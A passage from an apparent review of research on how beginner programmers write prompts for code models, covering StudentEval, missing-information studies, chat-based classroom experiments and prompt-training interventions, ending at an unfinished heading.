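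Babe and colleagues looked for prompts whose result for the student was unusual. They call a prompt a "reliable failure" if it failed for the student but has a pass@1 above 80% over repeated runs with a model, and an "unreliable success" if it passed for the student but has a pass@1 below 20%. They found two reliable failures with StarCoderBase and one with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Unreliable successes made up nearly 10% of the successful prompts with the smaller models and less than 3% with the larger ones. Since the students had used Codex, some of these cases may reflect a difference between the models rather than luck.

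Although extreme luck was therefore rare, moderate luck was not, since the average Last Success prompt worked only about half the time with StarCoderBase. A student who saw such a prompt pass might have remembered it as an example of good prompting, while another student with an equally good prompt might have seen it fail and rewritten it. Last Success prompts were also less reliable than First Success prompts. This could be because the problems were harder, or because each further attempt gave a mediocre prompt another chance to pass.

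Even successful prompts could produce programs that behaved differently. Babe and colleagues used StarCoderBase to generate programs from each prompt, ran them on the test inputs, and counted two programs as different if their outputs differed. Successful first prompts produced an average of 1.9 different programs each, and successful last prompts produced 2.2, though the true numbers may be higher.

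The model scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, larger models improved more on the prompts that had worked for students than on those that had failed. Between the 1-billion and 15.5-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase, pass@1 rose from 13.0% to 51.7% on Last Success prompts, but only from 1.4% to 7.7% on Last Failure prompts. Lucchetti and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2024 on two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and found that the prompts "remain challenging". Both versions are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which could probably fill in more of what the students left out.

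### Learning to write "return"

StudentEval contains a hint that the tests taught students at least one specific lesson. A Python function can return a value to the code that called it, or it can print the value on the screen. The two look alike to a person watching the screen, but not to a test:

```python
def add(a, b):
    print(a + b)

assert add(2, 3) == 5
```

This function displays 5 and fails. It returns nothing, which Python represents as `None`, and `None` does not equal 5.

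Babe and colleagues noticed that Codex tended to print its results unless the prompt told it otherwise. "Return" was among the most distinctive words in all four subsets, and they suggest that students may have learned to include it. One student told Nguyen and colleagues about leaving the word out, then adding it and seeing a return statement appear in the code. The student concluded that Charlie was looking for words that matched functions. That explanation was wrong, but including "return" was still useful, and it also avoided a common ambiguity, because a request for a function's "output" could mean either printing or returning.

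In a statistical analysis of the whole set, prompts that mentioned "return" had reliably higher pass rates with StarCoderBase. Pass rates were also higher for prompts that mentioned "list" and lower for those that mentioned the function's own name. These are correlations, and students who wrote "return" may have written better prompts in other ways. The researchers also did not measure whether "return" became more common as the session went on. Some students would have used it from the start, since they had met `return` in their programming course.

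### No measurable improvement within the session

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether practice helped by comparing students who attempted a given problem first with students who attempted it last. Using the same problem for both groups kept differences in difficulty from being mistaken for differences in skill. The researchers found no significant difference in success.

The test was less demanding than it sounds. The paper states that five students attempted each of the 48 problems first and five attempted it last. That makes 240 first attempts, but 120 students can have only 120 first problems. The numbers are consistent if "first" and "last" refer to positions within each half of the session, which had four problems with a time limit and four without. In that case, only two problems separated the first from the last. The students had also practised on three tutorial problems before the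 comparison began, and could have learned the easiest lessons there.

A small improvement could also have gone undetected. With 240 results in each group and a success rate of about 57%, a real gain of five percentage points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. The result makes a large, rapid improvement unlikely, but it does not rule out slow learning. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that prompting needs explicit teaching, and *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) reports that even a 45-minute lesson can improve students' performance.

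### People who had never programmed

Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, repeated the experiment with 67 undergraduates at Oberlin and Wellesley who had no programming experience beyond an occasional school activity. They used the same software, the same version of Codex and 24 of the same problems. Each participant completed a longer tutorial and then attempted four problems with no time limit. The table compares them with the earlier students, who also attempted four problems of these kinds without a time limit.

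| | After one course | No programming |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Prompts submitted per problem | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Average pass@1, all prompts | 26% | 8.8% |
| Average pass@1, successful prompts | 62% | 42% |

The non-programmers tried more often and succeeded less. One submitted 90 prompts and solved two problems, and another tried 42 times without solving any. Three participants solved all four, but their prompts had an average pass@1 of only 3% to 15% when Feldman and Anderson reran them with StarCoder, so the researchers attributed their success to luck. All the participants had heard of ChatGPT or GPT-3, but the researchers found no sign that experience with other chatbots helped with this task.

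The two groups received the same feedback, but the non-programmers could use less of it. They rarely mentioned the generated code, and those who did had trouble understanding it. One participant saw "none" as the output and could tell that the answer was wrong, but not which part of the description was wrong. Someone who had taken a programming course might have recognised that the function had returned nothing.

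The difficulty was uneven. In `andCount`, for example, the input is a list of four strings made up of hyphens and ampersands, and the function counts the ampersands. Ten of the 11 non-programmers who attempted it succeeded on their first try, often with a plain request such as "count the number of & symbols that are given in the input". Their prompts averaged a pass@1 of 94%, compared with 58% for the students who had taken a course. Those students often described the data's structure incorrectly, while the non-programmers mostly left it out.

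The same 11 people submitted 63 prompts for `readingIceCream`, and none of them worked. Each string in this problem contains several items separated by tabs, the last of which is a number, and the function adds up these numbers. Feldman and Anderson judged that 29 of the prompts gave enough information, including "add values at the end of each line and output the sum". A person looking at the examples would probably understand that request, but Codex did not receive them and never produced a correct program from it.

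The failures affected how some participants saw themselves. In the earlier study, 23 of the 120 students complained that Charlie had failed to understand good descriptions. The non-programmers, chosen because they did not know how to program, were more inclined to blame themselves, and one wrote, "I feel incredibly stupid not knowing what was happening."

The programming course may not explain the whole gap, because the groups differed in other ways. Students were not randomly assigned to the course, and those who chose it may already have been more comfortable with technical descriptions. The non-programmers also worked in a shared computer room rather than over Zoom, and none came from Northeastern. Most were studying subjects outside STEM, and they reported unusually high anxiety about mathematics.

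### How far the results reach

The success rates are the findings most likely to be out of date. Both studies used code-davinci-002, a version of Codex that solved 46% of HumanEval. It was among the best code models available when Nguyen and colleagues began their pilot study in November 2022, but OpenAI retired it in January 2024, so nobody can repeat either experiment exactly. Codex also processed each prompt without access to earlier attempts, and students could not ask it what had gone wrong. Lucchetti and colleagues point out that a chat model would lead to different interactions.

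OpenAI released ChatGPT between the pilot and the main study, and students who took part in the last month did significantly better than earlier participants. They may have been more familiar with language models or have finished their programming course more recently. The participants mostly learned to program before code models were common, so later beginners may start with different habits.

All the participants attended selective American institutions that require fluent English, so the studies are a poor guide to how often other beginners would succeed. People with less preparation probably wouldn't have found the task easier, though. The 19 participants in the pilot study had taken more than one programming course and solved about 69% of their problems, so further courses may help but did not remove the difficulty.

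The students also spent an average of only 43 minutes on the problems, with a new task every few minutes and no teacher to explain a failure. Someone who uses a code model for weeks on their own project has more time to notice patterns and a stronger reason to persist.

Finally, the examples may have been hard to interpret. In the interviews, about 10% of the students said they had trouble understanding a problem. Two experienced teachers read the 655 failing prompts in StudentEval's subsets, and Babe and colleagues removed 74 of them, or 11%, because the student had misunderstood the task. Misreading the examples seems to explain a minority of the failures, although a reader can miss a misunderstanding when the prompt is vague.

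## When a revised prompt fails again, is the wording at fault or is information missing?

Most of the students seem to have understood what the functions should do, so their failures need another explanation. Many students blamed their vocabulary, and some teachers have suspected the same. Lucchetti and colleagues used the StudentEval prompts to compare two hypotheses. The first is that students give the model all the information it needs, but in words that a model trained largely on experts' code handles badly. The second is that students don't realise how much information the model needs and leave some of it out. The answer matters for teaching because a list of technical terms would help with the first problem but not the second.

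### Changing the words

To test the first hypothesis, the researchers took 953 prompts, the first and last that each student wrote for each problem. Two teachers of introductory programming marked every reference to any of 12 concepts, such as strings, lists, loops and returning a value. The typical prompt contained three technical terms. A program then replaced every reference to one concept with the same alternative term and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In a prompt about prime numbers, for example, "integers" became "whole numbers".

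The 65 alternatives came from students' own prompts, so some were more technical than the words they replaced and others less. The researchers ran the original and altered prompts on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and generated 200 programs from each prompt. Since the two versions differed in only one term, that term probably caused any consistent change in the pass rate.

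Most replacements had little effect on pass@1, and the rest usually lowered it. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for four replacements with relatively large effects.

| Original | Replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | print | −19 | −21 | −48 |
| return | display | −11 | −8 | −20 |
| string | set of characters | −8 | −8 | −15 |
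| print | return | +7 | +6 | +23 |

Lucchetti and colleagues report no statistically reliable gains from substituting standard terms, which suggests that vocabulary is not the main obstacle in weak prompts. In their detailed results for GPT-4o mini, however, seven of the 65 replacements reliably raised the pass rate, including the standard terms "return", "list" and "typecast" (convert a value to another type, such as the text `'7'` to the number 7). The three models together make 195 comparisons, so about five such gains would appear by chance even if wording had no effect. The gain from "typecast" is harder to attribute to chance, but it was eight points at most.

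The main exception is the last row of the table. A student who writes "print" instead of "return" has asked for the wrong behaviour. Replacing "list" with "set" also changes the request, because a Python set discards duplicates and has no order, and this lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 19 points. The wording effects were therefore largest where a word changed what the prompt asked for. The researchers' study of missing information even lists "return not print" as a clue for one of the problems.

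The experiment is a weaker test of vocabulary than its size suggests. Many of the prompts lacked information, and replacing "list" with a synonym can't fix a prompt that doesn't mention rounding. The researchers also changed only one concept at a time, so they never corrected all the terms in a prompt that had three odd ones. A stricter test would correct every term in prompts that were otherwise complete.

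### Following the clues

For the second hypothesis, the researchers studied 290 prompt trajectories. A trajectory consists of all the prompts one student wrote for one problem, in order. The trajectories came from 33 problems on which at least five students had submitted more than once.

Four experienced programming teachers listed the clues for each problem, usually between three and eight. They noted which clues each student's first prompt contained, then classified every edit by whether it added a clue, deleted one, removed detail from one, reworded one without removing detail, or left the information unchanged.

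The researchers then drew a graph for each problem. They grouped prompts by the test results of the code they produced, so two prompts that led to the same wrong outputs belonged to the same state, even if their wording was very different. The graph for `total_bill` has ten states, one for success and nine for different failures. A student's path through the graph shows which edits changed the code's behaviour. If an edit takes the student back to a set of wrong results they have already seen, the path contains a cycle.

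One student, labelled S23, went through such a cycle on `total_bill` and gave up after four prompts:

1. The first prompt described each purchase as "the item purchased, the price, the tax". The function should add up the prices and taxes, apply the overall sales tax and return the total.
2. The second prompt changed "tax" to "taxes" in one sentence.
3. The third changed it back and explained that the prices and tax were the last two components of the list. This returned the student to an earlier failure.
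4. The fourth replaced the sentence about adding with one that multiplied the amount purchased by the price of each item.

S23 had misread the data. In `['eggs', 6, 0.99]`, the 6 is a quantity and the 0.99 is a price, but S23's first prompt treated them as a price and a tax, and the next two edits kept the mistake. A program that followed the first prompt literally would add all six numbers in the basket to get 14.98, then return about 16.03 after tax instead of 15.44. The test without sales tax could have exposed the mistake, because its expected answer is 14.43, not 14.98.

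The fourth prompt corrected it, and the code then produced the same test results that many other students got before they succeeded by adding the clue about rounding. S23 stopped there without ever mentioning rounding. One more sentence about it would probably have made the prompt work.

The graph covers 13 students. According to its labels, the ten who solved the problem all added the rounding clue in their last edit, and the other three never added it. One of those three was S23. Another had every other clue and twice reworded the sales tax clue. The third described the list in a way that led to code that expected an extra level of nesting.

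### Complete prompts and cycles

Across all 33 problems, students' last prompts passed 90% of the time if they contained every clue and 29% of the time if at least one was missing. These figures come from the version published in April 2025. In an October 2024 draft, Lucchetti and colleagues reported a smaller gap, 86% versus 40%, for 303 trajectories.

The students used Codex and normally stopped as soon as a prompt passed. If a complete prompt failed, a student could make a small edit and try again, so the 90% figure is closer to an eventual success rate than to the chance of passing on one try (pass@1). The researchers also ran the students' last prompts on newer models and measured pass@1, which avoids this problem.

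| Model and measure | Every clue present | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, the student's own result | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pass@1 | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pass@1 | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, pass@1 | 86% | 46% |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the newer models, did much better with both kinds of prompt and could fill in some of what students had left out. But it still did 40 points better with complete prompts than with incomplete ones, a gap about as large as the bigger Llama model's.

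Trajectories with a cycle succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest, and the rate fell to 14% if the cycle had more than three steps in the graph. Clues were missing in 90% of the edits within cycles. Two-thirds of those edits only reworked what was already in the prompt, and 43% of these reworkings did not change the level of detail in any clue.

Forty-four trajectories broke out of a cycle. In 20 of them, the student added detail to an existing clue, and in 13 the student added a new one. Only seven escaped through a trivial edit. Stuck students could therefore sometimes get out by describing a vague point more precisely or by adding a sentence about a case they had ignored.

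Part of the difference between 30% and 72% follows from the definition of a cycle. A student must fail at least twice to see the same failure again, so a trajectory that succeeds on the first or second attempt cannot contain a cycle. Hard problems also lead to more failures, and so more chances to repeat one. The figures show that a repeated failure is a useful warning, but they don't measure how much harm the repetition itself does.

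### How strong is the case for missing information?

Missing clues made a prompt much more likely to fail, but with Codex, 29% of the student prompts that lacked clues still passed. Lucchetti and colleagues write that such prompts "almost always fail", which their figures don't support. The draft of their paper used the same phrase and gave the pass rate as 40%.

The successful prompt from the grocery example is one of these cases. It omits the instruction to return the total, which is one of the eight clues. On the graph for that problem, only three of the ten successful students had all eight clues in their final prompts. Some clues matter more than others. A model can infer from the name `total_bill` that the function returns a total, but the need for two decimal places is harder to infer.

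The researchers sorted most of the incomplete prompts that passed into three groups. Some prompts contained hardcoded test answers. In others, the function signature supplied the missing information, for example through the name `sales_tax`. In the rest, a mistaken description happened to lead to correct code. A student might describe joining strings when the data consists of lists, but the code can still pass because Python uses `+` for both. Because of these cases, the researchers consider the observed success rate an upper limit for prompts with partial information. This is fair for the hardcoded answers but less convincing for informative names, since the model receives the signature as part of its input and a person who relies on it has not made a mistake.

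How the researchers chose the clues is a more serious problem. The teachers built the lists partly from what successful prompts had in common, so prompts containing those clues were bound to look successful to some extent. The researchers checked the exceptions and found no student who seemed to have used a different set of clues, which reduces the concern, but a list written from the reference solutions alone would have been a more independent standard. The lists also contain entries that a good prompt should not include, such as "hardcodes numbers" for a function about Fibonacci numbers, so "every clue" cannot mean every entry on the list.

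Annotators can also mark a clue as present when it is wrong. They credited S23's first prompt with explaining the structure of the list, and the researchers comment that "it was already described well", although the student had confused quantities with prices. This suggests that S23 first misunderstood the tests and left out the instruction to multiply as a result.

The researchers also tested the two hypotheses in different ways. They changed the wording of prompts and observed what happened, but to test information they compared prompts that students had written. A student who leaves out a clue may also be confused about the task or be working on a harder problem, so the missing clue may not be why the prompt failed. A fairer comparison would add the missing clue to a failed prompt and run it again, much as later experiments vary the amount of detail automatically.

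Of the edits that led directly to success, 28% added detail to an existing clue, 11% were trivial and 4% removed detail, so 43% of these successes followed rephrasing without a new clue. Lucchetti and colleagues mistakenly conclude from this that such rephrasing "leads to success less than half the time". To find out how often it succeeds, we would also need to know how many rephrased prompts failed. They do report a success rate for very incomplete prompts. When a prompt had fewer than half the clues, adding or removing detail in existing ones led to success only 10% of the time.

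### Complete prompts that still failed

Some prompts contained every clue and still produced wrong code. One problem was to capitalise every other letter of a string. Three students received code that capitalised the right letters but put them all at the front, so that `'abcd'` became `'ACbd'` instead of `'AbCd'`. Another student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary named `planets`, with a prompt that said to count a key "if the key is a planet". Codex translated this as `if key in planets`, which is true of every key in the dictionary, including those that are not planets.

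The order of the steps also caused trouble. In `sort_physicists`, each entry has a name, a graduation year and a subject, and the function should return the physicists' names in order of year. Codex repeatedly wrote code that collected just the names and then sorted them alphabetically, because the years were no longer available. When one student added a comma after "return just the names", Codex wrote a correct program. The comma may have made it clearer that the order was a separate instruction, but Codex might also have written a correct program from the old prompt on another run.

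Adding missing information is good general advice for a failed prompt, but sometimes removing information helps instead. A student working on the planets problem had mentioned in the prompt that the keys began with a capital letter, which was true but irrelevant. Codex used the capital letter to decide what counted as a planet. After the student deleted the phrase, Codex listed the eight planets by name and the code passed.

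An independent analysis also suggests that the amount of information in a prompt is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it will succeed. *From Prompts to Propositions* (Alfageeh, Kazemi Zarkouei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to translate 1,872 prompts by 203 beginners into lists of logical constraints. For example, a request for a Python function that counts the zeros in a list becomes three constraints: the answer is a Python function, it counts elements, and those elements are zeros. Successful and unsuccessful attempts had similar numbers of constraints overall.

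This is consistent with the clue study, because a prompt can have many constraints and still lack the one that matters. A function's name and a rounding rule each count as one constraint, however much they affect the tests. The two studies differ more on what struggling students do. Alfageeh and colleagues found that students who failed often made larger changes and switched strategy partway through, while students in the clue study often got stuck making trivial edits. The tasks and models differed, so both findings may be right, and either kind of edit can fail to supply the missing detail.

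### A larger class and a chat model

*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined what more than 900 students left out when they could converse with the model. The students were taking a 2024 introductory C programming course for engineers at the University of Auckland. They saw a picture of inputs and expected outputs and had to get GPT-4o mini to write a matching function named `foo`, as the tests required. The model received only the conversation. Students could run the latest code against the tests, send another message or start again, but they could not edit the code.

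Each of the two laboratory sessions had three problems. The first session's were short exercises, such as adding up the even numbers in an array (C's basic kind of list). The second session's were harder and included sorting part of an array and adding binary numbers. The researchers took about half of the failed first prompts for each problem, 1,286 in all, and recorded which necessary elements were missing. The table combines their figures by session.

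| Fault in a failed first prompt | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Return type missing | 89% | 76% |
| Argument names missing | 84% | 53% |
| Expected output missing or wrong | 81% | not applicable |
| Required inputs missing or wrong | 74% | 41% |
| Adequate explanation of the function missing | 68% | 68% |
| Order of arguments missing or wrong | 42% | 34% |
| Function name missing | 20% | 13% |
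| Irrelevant material included | 51% | 69% |

A function's return type is the kind of value it returns, such as a whole number, and its arguments are its inputs. Students omitted the return type most often, but this doesn't show that it was the most common cause of failure, because the researchers examined only failed prompts and nobody knows how many successful ones omitted it too. GPT-4o mini could often infer that a count of negative numbers should be a whole number. The tests didn't require particular argument names, but Pădurean and colleagues counted their absence as an omission because the picture showed the names and good names make code easier to read.

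Some omissions mattered more than others, as one student's conversation shows. The first message accurately described the function that adds up even numbers, and GPT-4o mini wrote code that did the job but named the function `sum_even_numbers`. The code failed because the tests called `foo`. The student asked for the right name in the second message and, in the third, asked the model to rename an input from `length` to `size`, which the tests did not require. Few students forgot the function's name, but forgetting it could make an otherwise correct program fail, since `foo` can't be inferred from a description of adding even numbers.

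The number of omissions was also a poor predictor of how long a repair would take. On three of the six problems, it had no significant correlation with the number of messages in the student's conversations. On the other three, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.19, so omissions accounted for less than 4% of the variation in messages. Some omissions were harmless. The researchers also found that missing inputs, argument names and return types tended to occur together, so a student who realised that the function's interface needed describing could supply them all in one message.

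After the harder session, students described how they had dealt with incorrect code, and the researchers analysed the answers of 174 whose first prompts had failed. Most often, these students said they had clarified their intent or added detail, and many said they had gone back to the picture of the problem. Fewer mentioned studying the failed tests and error messages or tracing what the code did. One student deliberately submitted the same description several times, because differences between the resulting programs gave an idea of what the model had not understood. Others pasted the failed test into the next message and let the model fix the code.

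These are students' recollections, which the researchers have not yet compared with the recorded conversations. "Clarifying" could mean adding a missing rule or saying the same thing again, and one frustrated student reported having to "paraphrase my demand many, many times". Almost none of the strategies was significantly related to the number of problems solved, but that number is a poor measure of how well a strategy worked, because students needed to solve only one of the three harder problems for their marks and some stopped there.

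### What the two studies share, and what had changed

Both studies suggest that beginners' failed prompts usually leave something out. Lucchetti and colleagues give better evidence that omissions matter, because they compared complete prompts with incomplete ones. Pădurean and colleagues show that omissions were also common in a different programming language, with a newer model and many more students. Students in both studies often overlooked the missing information. Those in the earlier study tinkered with their wording, and those in the later one reported going back to their own intentions and the picture more often than to the tests and the code, which could have shown them where the program went wrong.

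Chat made it easier to correct one part of a prompt without damaging another. With Codex, every new prompt had to contain the whole description, so an edit could damage something that had been right. S23's last prompt, for example, added the instruction to multiply but dropped the instruction to add up the results. In a chat, the first description stays in the conversation and the next message can be a single correction, though the student still has to know what to correct.

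Of the 920 students who tried the easier problems, 887 (96%) solved all three. Earlier students solved 57% of problems with Codex, but the comparison is weak because the 920 students had a week, earned marks for finishing and worked on different problems. Pădurean and colleagues also had no group that used GPT-4o mini without conversation, so they cannot separate the chat's contribution from the model's.

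Some students wanted to correct the code by hand. *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (2025) describes what students do when they have that option. They typically edited the code after a generated program had failed, and made short, specific corrections. Someone who knows that the only fault is a missing call to `round` can add it directly instead of working out how to ask the model for it. The stronger students edited less and needed fewer interactions overall.

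Students can also succeed often when they do not have to infer the function from examples. Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues (2026), in *Commenting with Copilot*, studied 1,161 students in a second-year Java course between 2023 and 2026. The students saw a picture of a finished program and wrote comments from which GitHub Copilot had to reproduce its behaviour. They could revise the comments as often as they liked after seeing test results, and 99.3% of submissions eventually passed. They mostly kept their comments from one attempt to the next. These students had more training than the beginners, and the finished program showed them every rule they needed to mention. The patterns were broadly similar in all four years, so better models probably don't fully explain their success.

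## Does practice with test feedback make people better at asking?

Almost every student in the Copilot course eventually got working code, but that does not mean they became better at asking for it. Practice can have three results, and any of them can happen without the others. The student with the grocery bill passed the problem by adding a sentence about rounding. Someone who had become better at asking would mention rounding in the first prompt of the next problem about money. Someone who now understood the problem or the code better could explain why 15.4401 was wrong, or find the line that needed to change.

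Passing is the easiest of the three to record, so most studies report it. Nguyen and colleagues looked for improvement from one problem to the next and found none within a 75-minute session. Later classroom studies gave students more practice, and a few experiments tested people on new problems afterwards.

### Practising on pictures

*Prompt Problems* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming exercise in which students see a picture of inputs turning into outputs and write a prompt for code that does the same. One picture shows five judges holding up score cards, with the highest and lowest crossed out, and the program should average the other three. The researchers had first tried the idea on 15 graduate students in computer science, and even they often wrote incomplete prompts.

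Their web tool, Promptly, supplies the first few words of the prompt, sends the finished text to an OpenAI model and runs the returned code on a set of tests. If the code fails, the student sees the code and only the first failing test, so that they deal with one fault at a time. As in Nguyen and colleagues' study, the student cannot edit the code, and each new prompt has to be complete. Students must solve each problem to reach the next.

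Prather, Denny and colleagues ran optional trials of Promptly in two University of Auckland courses in July 2023, then made it a small part of two labs in the introductory Python course (*Interactions with Prompt Problems*, 2024). The exercises were worth about 0.2% of the final grade, and roughly half the class attempted them in the first lab.

| Lab | Function | Students | Solved it | Solved it on the first try |
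|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | `counter`: count the zeros in a list | 202 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | `initials`: take the first letter of each word | 108 | 100% | 69% |
| 10 | `repeat`: repeat each number that many times | 107 | 97% | 63% |
| 11 | `scramble`: shift letters along the alphabet | 147 | 71% | 27% |
| 11 | `arrange`: sort capitals, then small letters in reverse | 97 | 85% | 21% |
| 11 | `speak`: swap letters for similar-looking digits | 80 | 75% | 6% |

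Some of the jump from 16% to 69% in the first lab is selection, because students who gave up on `counter` never reached `initials`. The rest may be fast learning. Selection can't explain the whole jump, because even if all 32 students who solved `counter` at once were among the 108 who went on, they made up only 30% of that group.

A likelier reason is that `initials` was easier. One student solved it with "Write me a Python function called initials(words)", which describes nothing beyond the name, whereas the name `counter` doesn't specify what to count. Students also had to learn how the tool worked during the first problem, including that the tests accept only a function with the right name. In the second lab the researchers chose harder problems, and the first-try rate fell. Because everyone met the problems in the same order, the figures cannot separate learning from difficulty, as they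 could have if half the class had started with `initials`.

In the logs from the July trial, Prather and colleagues noticed that between failures some students seemed to try prompts without much thought, just to see what would happen. They had seen the same habit in students writing ordinary programs that were graded automatically. For the labs, they gave the functions informative names so that students would have somewhere to start. Also in the July trial, Denny and colleagues found a student who had copied the three example tests into the prompt, asked the model to "replicate this program", and submitted that prompt four times without success.

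Students who made very many attempts often changed a few words at a time instead of adding information. One wrote 30 prompts for `counter` and tried different function names in most of them. The last prompt also failed. It asked for a function that counts the zeros in "a list of integers called counter", which could mean that the list has that name rather than the function.

Another student submitted the same prompt for `scramble` 13 times, changing only the word in brackets. The thirteenth, "Write me a Python function called scramble("hello", 0)", passed, although it included no instruction to shift letters. The student then submitted 13 more prompts, many identical to the successful one, and they all failed.

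Other students learned something from the failures. One wrote 14 versions of a sentence about replacing letters with numbers that look similar before noticing that T had to become 7. A prompt that included this rule passed. The student then sensibly tried shorter versions to see which words were necessary, but also changed "similar" to "identical". Because each prompt was run only once, the student could not tell whether that change had caused the next two failures.

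Students who kept prompting after their first success shortened their next prompt by about three words on average. Prather and colleagues describe this as play. Alfageeh and colleagues, who analysed Promptly prompts for the three functions in the first lab, report that students had been explicitly encouraged to make successful prompts as short as possible. Shortening a prompt teaches students what the model can fill in, which is different from learning to describe what they want.

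The Promptly studies measured whether the generated code passed its tests and collected students' opinions about their own understanding. Many students wrote that the exercise made them think about what the code should do before asking for it. One looked up an unfamiliar function, `ord`, to follow the generated code, while another said they had learned little because the code used so many functions they didn't know. The studies did not test whether students could read or write code better afterwards.

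### When nearly everyone passes

Giacaman and colleagues give a much larger record of practice. Over four years, 1,161 students made 10,257 attempts at three Java classes (a simple calculator, a bank account and a shopping cart), or about three attempts per student for each class.

The researchers used a language model to classify the comments that students wrote for Copilot. About 77% stated what the code should do, such as returning false if an amount is below zero. Another 21% explained how to do it, for example by looping through a list and removing the item with a matching name. Fewer than 1% gave a reason. (The paper's text gives 52,172 as the total number of comments, but its table lists that as the number of "what" comments, out of a total of 67,787.) Students explained the method more often when the code had several steps. "How" comments made up 57% of those about loops and 94% of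 those about blocks that combined several actions.

These figures describe how students chose to write and don't show that either style works better. Students also rarely reworded their comments between attempts. In their first ten attempts at each task, 48.4% of comments were unchanged from the attempt before, 41.3% were new, 6.0% were deletions and 4.4% were rewrites of earlier comments. However, students worked in a code editor and pasted the result into the testing system, so the researchers could not see any rewriting done before submission.

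The 99.3% pass rate shows that the activity was manageable for students who had a week and lost no marks for failed attempts. It is a very poor measure of learning, because it counts eventual success regardless of failed attempts and is so close to 100% that better prompting could hardly raise it. The activity ran in four years, but each group of students did it for only one week. A rise in first-attempt passes from one task to the next would be better evidence of learning, provided that the tasks were equally hard.

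Of the 1,158 students who wrote a reflection, 92 said that prompting improves with practice and 576 worried that relying on AI too much could weaken learning. The question was open-ended, so students who didn't mention practice may still have found it useful.

Finished work also may not show how a student produced it. For *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories and programs from an introductory Python class. Students had one lecture period to complete a number-guessing game, and more than 80% reused the model's code directly. Those who handed over the whole task often scored as well as those who used the model more selectively, so a teacher could not tell from the marks who had worked through the problem.

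### Repairing the code instead of the prompt

Promptly and the Copilot activity both required students to revise their descriptions. When students can choose, many fix the code instead. *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* analyses 13,305 interactions by 355 students in an introductory Python course. The students could send messages to GPT-4o mini, edit the code it produced, and run the generated or edited code against hidden tests.

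Students edited code in about 16% of their sessions on basic problems and in 26% to 28% of sessions on harder ones. They often edited and ran the code in short cycles, and most edits changed a single line. In one session, the model's function sorted the right part of a list but did not return the list. After several rounds, the student added `return lst` by hand and passed, but the prompt still did not say that the function should return anything. The edit may well show that the student understood the code, but it gave the student no practice in writing a fuller prompt.

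The course also included three supervised programming tests without AI. On the basic problems, students with higher marks in these tests needed fewer messages to succeed and edited code in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 21.5% for the other students. The researchers suspect that the stronger programmers wrote better prompts early on, but they did not analyse what the prompts said. It is also unclear whether prompting improved students' programming or knowing how to program helped them prompt.

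### Teaching people what to mention

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested whether people can learn to write requirements, or statements of what a program must do. They randomly assigned 32 people with little prompting experience to one of two 40-minute training sessions and excluded two who lost interest, leaving 15 in each group. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce a small game and a specialised chatbot from examples before the training, then did the same for a different game and chatbot afterwards. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the results.

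One group watched a 20-minute video about prompting and then practised alone with ChatGPT. The other group described a Tetris game and an email proofreader to a tutoring chatbot, which compared their requirements with an expert's list. If a learner left out the title above the Tetris board, the tutor might ask what was at the top. If a learner wrote only that keys should move the pieces, the system could show a flawed game in which pieces moved upwards. The tutored group never wrote a complete prompt during training.

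Each prompt's score was the average of two percentages: the share of the expert's requirements it stated correctly, and the share of the desired features that appeared in GPT-4o's output. The average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the group trained on requirements. In the other group, it started at 24.8% and rose by only 0.7 points. The trained group left out fewer requirements, 3.2 on average instead of 5.6, but the number they got wrong rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

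Half of this score measures what participants practised in training, so the 12.7-point improvement in the output is more convincing than the improvement in the prompts. The training also affected how people revised. When participants later saw what their chatbot prompt produced, eight of the 15 in the requirements group made meaningful changes to the requirements. In the other group, only two changed any requirements, and the rest changed the wording or nothing.

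This is good evidence for the second kind of result, a better first prompt on a new task. It is weaker evidence about the test feedback loop. The people who practised alone could see what their prompts produced but had no tests to point to a particular mistake. Ma and colleagues suspect that their first prompts were too incomplete for the output to give useful clues, and that ChatGPT's variability added to the confusion. A failing test might have helped with the incomplete prompts. The groups also received different instruction, not just different feedback, and nobody retested them later.

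*Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 15 professional developers at the consulting company Accenture. The coach works inside the code editor. It scores a prompt on eight qualities, including clarity, constraints and error handling, and asks questions about the weak ones, such as what the function should do with an empty list. Each developer wrote prompts for three tasks, spent an hour on them with the coach, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. The average score rose from 63.04 to 71.69 out of 100, an increase of 13.7%.

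GPT-4.1 gave these scores using the same set-up that had coached the developers. Mehra and colleagues did not run any code to check whether the new prompts worked better. The largest gains were in constraints and error handling, which were among the weakest qualities at the start and so natural targets for the coach's questions. The developers may have learned to specify programs more fully, or to write prompts that GPT-4.1 scores highly. For example, a prompt that specifies how to handle an empty list can score higher even if the list is never empty.

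The study had no comparison group, and all the developers did one set of three tasks before the coaching and a different set of three afterwards, so a difference between the two sets could account for part of the gain. All 15 developers agreed that the coach had improved their prompt writing, but this again measures opinion.

### What carries over to new problems

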